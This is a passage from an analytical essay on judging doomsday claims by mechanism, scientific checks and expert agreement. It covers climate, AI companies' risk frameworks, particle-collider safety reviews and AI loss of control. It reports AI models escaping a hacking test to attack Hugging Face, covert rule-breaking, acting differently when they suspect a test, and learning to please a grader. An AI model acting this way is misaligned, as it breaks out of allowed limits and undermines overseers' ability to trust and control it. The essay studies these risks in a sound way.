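Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs, which chemical companies could replace fairly easily. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) criticise Shue on this point in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. Their main target is an article he wrote in 2018, but the criticism also applies to his condition about costs. They argue that he writes as if the remedy were ready and only the will to use it were missing. Making ammonia, plastics, steel and cement produces 31% of annual greenhouse gas emissions, more than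 generating electricity does, and billions of people depend on food grown with ammonia-based fertiliser. A hasty transition could cause hunger or keep poor countries poor, which would be catastrophes too. No single actor could choose the safe option either, because the choice is spread across many governments with different and partly legitimate interests.

They also object to setting probability aside. Someone who knows which conditions would trigger a disaster, and how far those conditions have already accumulated, can often judge whether it is likely. If the East Antarctic ice sheet would take several centuries to melt, for instance, people might have time to adapt, and a richer world would adapt better.

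This is a good objection to a rule that leads directly from a mechanism to urgent action. It is a much weaker objection to using the mechanism condition as a filter, because Steigleder and colleagues agree that climate change threatens a catastrophe and that people must combat it. Their argument is about how to do so without causing other catastrophes.

### What AI companies require

AI companies use a similar filter to decide which catastrophes to prepare for. The industry's Frontier Model Forum (2025), in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, counts a "credible pathway to extreme harm" among the features that justify special measures against a risk. In the April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a risk has to meet four criteria:

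- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway to the catastrophe, and to define at least one scenario along that pathway that Meta can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be devastating, large in scale and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm in this way, at this scale or for this cost, without general-purpose AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly undo it.

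Requiring a simulation lets Meta test the pathway. For cyberattacks, the company starts with simple hacking puzzles. If a model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, with ten attempts per puzzle, it moves on to harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic network of several computers with standard defences. A story about aliens and satellites would fail this requirement because nobody could say what to simulate.

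OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has nearly the same criteria, some of which the company credits to Meta. It also requires that tests be able to measure the relevant abilities, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI notes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, which amounts to the exemption from track-record tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

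Both companies can list a risk before the preconditions of a disaster start accumulating. They then test each new model for those preconditions. OpenAI, for example, has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of "Critical" is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

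In OpenAI's 2025 framework, this kind of self-improvement met the criteria, but several other abilities that people associate with losing control of AI did not. These included a model's ability to hide its capabilities during tests, undermine safeguards, and survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI made them "research categories", which it studies because it can't yet describe or measure the threat well enough, or because they could weaken its defences against other risks.

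Meta added loss of control to its list in 2026, while acknowledging that its understanding of the threat was at an early stage. It defines this as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems with significant influence on the world. Meta reasons that many possible disasters involve the failure of the same few controls. It concentrates on two of these controls, testing a system before release and monitoring it in use, and doesn't try to list all the disasters that might follow. This resembles Shue's shortcut of blocking a necessary condition.

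The approach leaves the last step of the pathway unexplained. Meta states in a footnote, "we assume that catastrophic harm would eventually materialize" once a system stops performing as intended. This assumption may well be true, but the first criterion was supposed to establish how the catastrophe would come about.

### Loss of control, step by step

People who fear that AI will cause human extinction describe the mechanism in different ways. A common version has six steps:

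1. AI systems take over AI research, and their abilities grow faster than developers can test them.
2. Training gives a system aims that its developers did not intend.
3. The system behaves well in tests but keeps these aims.
4. It breaks through the limits its operators have set, for example by hacking into other computers.
5. People find that they can't stop it or take back control.
6. It acts in ways that kill everyone.

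The evidence that AI is taking over research is strong and recent. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy. One instance of Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and another rated how automated it was. The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but no kind of task that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

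Claude was grading its own role, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but lenient grading would not easily explain such a large rise. The conjecture is that automation will lead to runaway progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). Runaway progress would require AI to take over nearly all the work, including the parts hardest to automate.

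There is also evidence that training can produce unintended aims. Developers train models partly by having a grader score their answers, and a model might learn to please the grader instead of doing what people want. The two aims usually lead to similar behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gives an example from programming. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop, and starts writing loops that way. It may be trying to get a better score, or it may have inferred that users prefer such loops too.

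To separate these explanations, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run and trained them on invented documents, from which the models learned that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. However, the original run included no safety training, and seeking a high score is very different from seeking power. It is a conjecture that such tendencies would grow into a lasting aim that a system pursues outside training, against its developers' wishes.

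Models also behave differently when they suspect a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that special training had cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model more often reasoned that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made it less likely to break rules, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Nobody has shown that a model has hidden a hostile long-term plan through testing, although a model that did this well would leave little evidence.

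In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This is good evidence that an AI system can take serious unauthorised actions without wanting power. The immediate damage was limited, and nothing suggests that the models were trying to escape permanently.

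No AI system has put itself permanently beyond human control, but some conditions that would make control harder to regain are accumulating. Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to 凤凰网, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. People could not read this much material themselves, so their oversight depends on monitors they have to trust.

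The step from lost control to extinction is almost entirely conjecture. People can name ways in which a hostile system might kill everyone, such as an engineered pandemic, but no observation shows that a system would try or succeed. A common reply is that nobody needs to know how, just as someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This is a reasonable point about predicting a more capable opponent, but people are confident about the grandmaster because they have seen thousands of such games, and they have no record of contests between humanity and a more capable AI.

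AI is thus almost the reverse of the ozone case. In 1974 the chemists had a precise theory but had seen no damage. With AI, researchers have already observed several of the preconditions and some minor damage, but the theory connecting them to extinction is much weaker than the chemistry was. Loss of control over particular systems comes close to meeting the mechanism condition, but extinction meets it only if one accepts a general argument about what very capable systems would do as a substitute for the well-understood mechanism that Shue asks for.

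### The sceptics' case

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the step from automated research to runaway growth. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Economists estimate that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at the slowest part of the work, such as running experiments or building hardware.

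In a simple model, the disagreement depends on how quickly AI's abilities become harder to improve. Suppose that each doubling of those abilities doubles the research effort AI supplies, but that the next doubling requires 2ᵝ times as much effort as the last. Each doubling then takes 2ᵝ⁻¹ times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5, each takes about 0.7 times as long, and progress accelerates. If β is 1.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Anthropic's figures show that AI is supplying more of the effort, but not how large β is. They therefore do not refute Thorstad's objection, although it would be less persuasive if progress kept speeding up as the share of automated work rose.

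Thorstad also doubts arguments that advanced AI would seek power. Some researchers have proved that, for most goals in a large mathematical class, the best strategy keeps options open and so looks like power-seeking. He replies that a theorem about most possible goals doesn't show which goals training will produce. Experiments on trained models, such as the one on reward-seeking, are a better way to find out, and so far they have found something much more mundane than a drive to take over the world.

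Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on the later steps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that the risk depends on how much power people give AI systems, which a system's abilities alone do not determine. Companies and governments rarely trust a new technology with important tasks until it has proved reliable at less important ones. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at those smaller tasks, and people would notice. People can also limit what a system has access to, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down, as they do with other dangerous machinery. On this view, the story of a takeover is plausible only because it leaves out these opportunities to intervene.

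The Hugging Face attack counts both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI had not put the models in charge of anything. They got their access by breaking in, so a gradual process of earning trust would not have stopped them. But Hugging Face noticed the attack and called in the police before it knew who was responsible, and people can now learn from a failure that did limited harm. The argument is weakest for a system that can pass the smaller tests on purpose, so it matters whether models can hide their aims, and there is still little evidence on this.

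### How the filter goes wrong

A mechanism makes a story more convincing, sometimes more than it should. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

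The fear of "grey goo" owed much of its force to this effect. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. The arithmetic is correct, and Drexler noted that the machines would run out of chemicals long before then. But the image of replicators eating the planet caught on, and people paid less attention to the technology than to the doubling.

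The mechanism fails at that technology. The machines would need to find energy and the right elements wherever they went, get rid of heat, and build all their own parts from ordinary soil and water. Nobody knew how to make such a machine or was making progress towards one. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, and that one was very unlikely to arise by accident. Grey goo therefore fails both halves of Shue's condition. It would do better under a rule that required only an identifiable pathway, because Drexler had described one in some detail. Meta's requirement that it be able to simulate a scenario is a useful safeguard here, provided the simulation covers the doubtful parts.

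One remedy is to put a probability on each step. If six steps are all necessary, and each has a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance. But this method can also produce estimates that are too low. Someone who divides a story into enough steps, and hesitates to give any of them more than 70%, can make anything look improbable. At 90% per step, the same six steps give 53%. A disaster may also have several routes, in which case the probability of one route is lower than the probability of the disaster.

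Even a mechanism that engineers understand and can see coming may do little harm. With the Y2K bug, people overestimated how far the errors would spread.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real danger because nobody can explain it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, made medical staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in childbirth. The death rate in his clinic fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. The germ theory of disease had not yet been developed, and many doctors rejected his findings, partly because he had no good explanation of how dirty hands caused childbed fever.

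Semmelweis had many deaths to count, which people who warn of extinction do not. That is a reason to require a mechanism for one-shot risks, even though nobody would require one for childbed fever. But a one-shot risk can still give unexplained warnings, as the ozone hole over Antarctica did, and a filter based only on known mechanisms could miss them.

AI companies are poorly prepared for such surprises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Meta's April 2026 framework does provide for workshops with experts to identify new catastrophes. But three months before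 OpenAI's models broke out of their test, that framework listed AI systems escaping containment among the threats that needed more research before Meta could assess them rigorously.

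## Checking a claim against established science: the particle collider case

A doomsday claim can describe a mechanism in great detail and still be physically impossible. People can also check the claim against established science. It becomes less credible if the disaster would contradict a well-tested theory, or if the supposedly dangerous event has already happened many times in nature without harm. Neither check depends on the record of earlier doomsday predictions. Physicists have used both to assess fears about their own experiments.

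### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some of the physicists designing the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion, so they had to rely on calculation. The best-known calculation is in a report Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. It isn't clear how closely the wartime reasoning resembled it.

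Such a fire spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy than it loses. Fusion adds energy, but electrons in the hot air give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The three physicists compared the rates of energy gain and loss and, where they were unsure, chose the assumption under which a disaster was more likely. For example, they assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion. The true rate is probably no more than half that, according to a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about a comment by Zhao.

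Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains, according to the report's abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and at the most extreme temperatures the losses were less than three times the gains. But heating enough air to such a temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material burning with perfect efficiency, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

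Taking this doomsday claim seriously required only some calculations by a few physicists. They left open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. In 1979 two other physicists calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

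In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime project, would have called off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent looked into this story for *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up and that it was far too large.

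### Strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek discussed possible dangers in print, mentioning particles called strangelets, and said that a disaster was "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his remarks still set off a surge of media inquiries. The laboratory commissioned a review from Wilczek and three other physicists.

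Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three fears in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. One was that a collision would create a black hole, but gravity in the collisions would be weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of about 10²². Another was that empty space is not in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision would start a change to a more stable one, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. The third, on which they spent most of their effort, concerned strangelets.

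Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quarks, called up and down. Strange matter, which nobody has observed, would also contain strange quarks. If it were more stable than ordinary matter, a small lump of it (a strangelet) might absorb nuclei and convert them, and keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth. Four things would have to be true:

- Large amounts of strange matter are stable.
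- Lumps small enough for a collider to make are stable too, or at least last for a while.
- The lumps have a negative charge. Nuclei are positive, so a positive strangelet would repel them.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such lumps.

The reviewers had reasons to doubt each of these. Searches had found no strange matter, and theory suggested that small lumps would fall apart and that the most stable ones would be positively charged. Collisions also seemed unlikely to make strangelets, and RHIC seemed even less likely to make them than the less powerful machines physicists had already used.

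The Moon also provided evidence. It has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays, which are fast particles and nuclei from space, hit its surface directly. Energetic iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron nuclei in the surface about 60 billion times a second, or about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. If one of these collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now be a ball of strange matter.

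This argument may not hold, because cosmic rays arrive at great speed. A strangelet made on the Moon might break up before it stopped, whereas one made at RHIC could be almost at rest. The physicists Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some strangelets from these collisions would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. This second argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage on Earth but not long enough to reach a star. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), the physicists admit that somebody can always invent a hypothesis to escape the evidence. For instance, one could suppose that strangelets stop growing just before they reach the mass of the Earth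 and remain unnoticed inside stars.

A believer in hidden aliens can also adjust the story whenever someone objects. With strangelets, though, each adjustment adds an assumption about physics and makes the whole story less likely. Jaffe and colleagues add that an assumption which defeats the argument from the Moon gives no reason to think that RHIC would produce strangelets.

### Black holes

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva, collides protons at much higher energies than earlier colliders. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, it can't make black holes. But if space has extra dimensions, as some physicists have speculated, gravity could be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has yet observed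 directly.

CERN's safety reviewers relied heavily on cosmic rays. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated a 2003 review and set out the arithmetic. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so it has received more than 3 × 10²² of them. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so the Earth has been through the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface, has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹.

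The weak point is again speed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it could pass straight through the Earth. Some of those made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) dealt with this by assuming that the reassuring theory was wrong and black holes do not evaporate. They also assumed that black holes lose their charge, although the process that would remove it depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation.

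The outcome depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to do noticeable damage before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. Astronomers can see such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance is either harmless or already ruled out. The calculation assumes the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) presents a similar analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

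White dwarfs have another advantage as evidence, because astronomers would survive the destruction of a distant one and could notice that it was missing. A disaster that could happen only once on Earth can therefore leave a record elsewhere, provided it doesn't also kill everyone who might look. The Earth's own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, as Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, for the same reason that the record of extinction forecasts is uninformative. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone corrected its safety case for this. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction, which used estimates of when planets formed, still left the risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

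### The lawsuits

None of this satisfied Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. In 2008 they sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in Hawaii to stop the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September, ruling that American courts had no jurisdiction over the machine, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported. Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against him in August 2010 in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al*. It held that he had no standing to sue because he had shown only a speculative fear, not a "credible threat of harm". It added that the US government did not control the LHC.

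The requirement of a credible threat is a plausibility threshold, and it kept this claim out of court without a decision on whether the physics was right. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, noted that no lawsuit over the LHC had produced a ruling on the merits. He thought a judge would struggle to make one, because the stakes were too large for the usual balancing of harms and every possible expert witness had a personal stake, either a career in physics or a fear of being killed by a black hole. Johnson therefore proposed that judges also examine the people and institutions behind a safety argument for signs of bias, credulity or neglect.

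### A small probability multiplied by everyone alive

Kent thought the physicists were probably right that RHIC was safe, but that some of them had argued for its safety badly. They had called their upper bounds on the probability of disaster reassuring without multiplying those bounds by the number of people who would die.

With about 6 billion people alive at the time, a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the chance of destroying the Earth allows an expected loss of 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120,000 living people. Kent took the bound from the RHIC review's most cautious reading of the evidence from the Moon. In 2015 he found that he had accidentally doubled it, but the correct figure of 10⁻⁵ still allows an expected 60,000 deaths. An early draft of the review described a bound of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed this after Kent complained.

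The main bound that Dar and colleagues proposed, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten-year life, allows 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues also wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound would allow the Earth's destruction to be more likely than not over that time, since 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million times 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1.

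De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, which gives 120,000 deaths. His objection would be fair if Kent had treated the bound as an estimate. But an upper bound is only the highest risk that the evidence hasn't excluded, and Kent himself stresses that the real risk is zero if current theory is correct, so nobody should have expected that many deaths. Still, if the bound is the only reassurance on offer, it is sensible to ask, as Kent does, whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was that high. The reviewers' better defence was that they also had strong theoretical reasons to believe RHIC couldn't make dangerous strangelets.

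Kent also asked how low a bound should be. British rules for nuclear waste did not allow a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Applied consistently to an accident that would kill everyone, that standard requires a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or below 10⁻²² if future generations count equally. Critics objected that such limits would stop many ordinary activities, which is the practical version of the floodgates objection. Kent replied that nobody had yet shown this, and that more research could have lowered RHIC's bound considerably. He is probably right about RHIC, but given how often people make mistakes, it's hard to see how anyone could justify believing a figure like 10⁻²².

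### Allowing for a mistake in the safety argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allowed for such mistakes with the same calculation that Carter and Peterson's cancer example needs, which includes the risk if an estimate is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, the probability people need is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

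Suppose a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is unsound, and the risk in that case is 10⁻⁴. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The risk is about a hundred times what the report stated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A much smaller probability in the report would hardly lower the risk. Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Putting 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula in place of 10⁻⁹ lowers the total by only 1%.

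One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. The paper by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Kent's doubled figure stood in a published article for over a decade.

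Ord and colleagues distinguish three places to look for errors. The calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model can leave something out. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The background theory can also be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. Anyone who claimed then that it was billions of years old would have contradicted established physics, so checking claims against established science can also reject true ones.

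The risk if the argument is unsound, P(X|not A), is much harder to estimate. For illustration, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that its safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being unsound. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no good argument for a figure that low, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

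This seems too demanding, because a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger. Even if the white dwarf calculation contained an error, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right size, and black holes that the LHC could make and that did not evaporate. If each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster had a one in ten chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 10⁻⁴, and most physicists would consider one in ten far too high for some of them.

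Ord and colleagues have a stronger case for recommending several independent arguments. If each of three arguments has one chance in 1,000 of failing and they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻⁹. Giddings and Mangano's paper uses three arguments: black holes should evaporate, any that don't should keep their charge and so stop harmlessly in the Earth, and astronomical evidence addresses the remaining cases. But these arguments share some physics, so combining them helps less than if they were independent. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent suggested assigning people to look for flaws in the safety case, and Ord and colleagues recommend something similar.

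Some critics worried that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer, much as Hansson would, that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it.

### What science can say about AI

No established theory rules out machines more capable than people. Brains are physical systems, and no known law prevents other physical systems from doing what they do. Science does rule out some AI scenarios, such as one in which a system sends commands faster than light or builds an army of machines without a source of energy. But a system that hacked into computers, deceived people or helped to design a dangerous virus would break no law of physics. Biologists could test one part of an extinction scenario by checking whether a particular virus could spread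 as claimed.

The more important steps have no equivalent of the 1946 calculation. Konopinski and his colleagues could compare the gains with the losses because both depended on forces that physicists understood well. Nobody has a theory for calculating what aims a future AI system will acquire in training, or whether people could regain control of it.

Nothing in nature has settled the question either. Cosmic rays are reassuring about the LHC because many of them are more energetic than anything it produces, and they have done no harm. Past AI systems have not killed everyone, but they were less capable than the systems the warning is about. People who fear AI sometimes point to humans, whose intelligence has been bad for many other species. This is a loose analogy, because humans evolved to compete for food and territory and AI systems did not.

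Established science doesn't settle whether the warning about AI is true. That doesn't support the warning, any more than it supports the story about hidden aliens and weather satellites, but it is also no reason to be confident that AI is safe. A company that put the risk from its next model at one in a billion would need an argument at least as good as the one about white dwarfs, and nobody has such an argument.

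In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben suggests that the LHC's black holes may fall below the plausibility threshold while AI could be above it. He mentions that physicists largely dismissed the fear of black holes, while several research groups have spent millions of dollars studying the danger from AI. This is a weak reason by itself, since people can spend money on a mistake. A better reason is that physicists had evidence against the danger from black holes, and nobody has comparable evidence against the danger from AI. Judging the AI risk therefore comes down to rough judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal, and compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against the launch.

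### Kent's own speculation

More than twenty years after criticising the collider reviews, Kent made a speculative claim about AI himself. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, suggests that physicists may discover laws beyond quantum theory that could make far more powerful computers possible. In some idealised versions, finding the answer to a very hard problem would take little more effort than checking it. Kent thinks people may have about 30 years, perhaps fewer, before AI takes over fundamental research. If such a discovery is possible, he would rather people made it while they still design AI systems than leave it to systems that design themselves.

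Established science gives more reason to doubt this claim than to doubt the general warning about AI. Quantum theory has passed every test so far. Kent would look for new effects in living creatures, among other places, but he concedes that any effects there must be very subtle. He gives a credence of 10% to new kinds of measurement that quantum theory forbids, 4% to their making computers much more powerful in theory, and 1% to their doing so in the medium term. He also has a bet with the physicist Renato Renner, who has staked 100 cases of wine against Kent's one that physics will not go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040. Kent breaks even at those odds if his chance of winning is about 1%, so he doesn't need to be very confident to accept them.

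What makes the paper useful here is that Kent says what he would have to show before anyone should be swayed by his numbers. With *p* for the probability of the discovery and *I* for the size of its impact, he asks for:

- a lower bound on *p* that people can be confident in;
- an upper bound on *I*; and
- a search for other hypotheses whose *pI* is as high or higher.

He presents these as a guard against Pascal's mugging. The mugger fails the first two because he can't show that his story has any particular minimum probability and he sets no limit on the stakes. The third deals with the many-gods problem and Pinker's long list of menaces, since a large *pI* means little if a thousand other stories also have one.

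The first demand is the reverse of what Kent asked of collider physicists. Physicists who wanted to run a possibly dangerous experiment needed an upper bound on the probability of disaster. People who want others to act on a speculative danger need a lower bound, which ignorance doesn't provide. Science can often supply an upper bound by showing that an event contradicts a good theory or has never happened in nature. It supplies a lower bound much less often, usually when the event has happened before, as with asteroid impacts.

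Kent admits that he can't yet meet his own demands, and he asks only for more research. But he writes that credences a thousand times lower than his would still give very large values of *pI* and justify research programmes, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging requires a heavy discount. A thousandth of his 1% is one in 100,000. If the argument survives so large a cut in the probability, it depends mostly on the size of *I*, for which he gives no upper bound.

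## Using agreement among experts

Few people can check a calculation about white dwarfs or judge what aims an AI system will develop in training, so everyone else has to rely partly on experts. The last of Hopster's grounds for calling a danger realistic is the level and quality of agreement among them. But no expert has ever seen a one-shot risk come true, so it isn't obvious how much their agreement should count as evidence.

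### When agreement is evidence

The experts have to know about the subjects that the risk depends on. The chance of extinction from AI depends on how companies train models, how governments would respond to a system out of control, and whether a virus could kill everyone. An AI researcher understands the first of these, but may know no more than anyone else about the other two.

The experts' knowledge must also have proved reliable. The elders of a sect may agree that the world is about to end, but knowing the sect's scriptures better than anyone doesn't qualify them to predict it. People trust physicists because many of their predictions have come true, and AI researchers because the systems they build work. So this filter still relies on track records, but it uses the experts' record on questions that people can check as a reason to hear them on one that people can't.

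Ten opinions count for more than one only if the experts reached them separately. Suppose ten experts each have separate evidence that is twice as likely if a danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 should double them ten times, which gives roughly even odds. If all ten experts got their opinion from the same paper, there is only one piece of evidence, and the odds rise only to 2 to 1,000. The elders also have only one piece of evidence if they all heard the date from their prophet. By contrast, the evidence that people are warming the climate comes from sources including laboratory measurements of gases, thermometer readings and ice cores, and a mistake in one would not invalidate the others.

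Experts can also give the same number for different reasons. One may put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% because terrorists could use it to design a virus, and another because an AI system could escape human control. A reliable way to stop anyone from making dangerous viruses would sharply lower the first expert's estimate but barely change the second's. The two dangers also call for different precautions, so a government would need to know the reasons behind the number to decide what to do.

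### The climate panel's scale

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a method for reporting how confident its authors are in a finding. Under its 2010 guidance, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate the level of agreement as low, medium or high. They then use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. They normally attach a probability only to findings in which they have high confidence.

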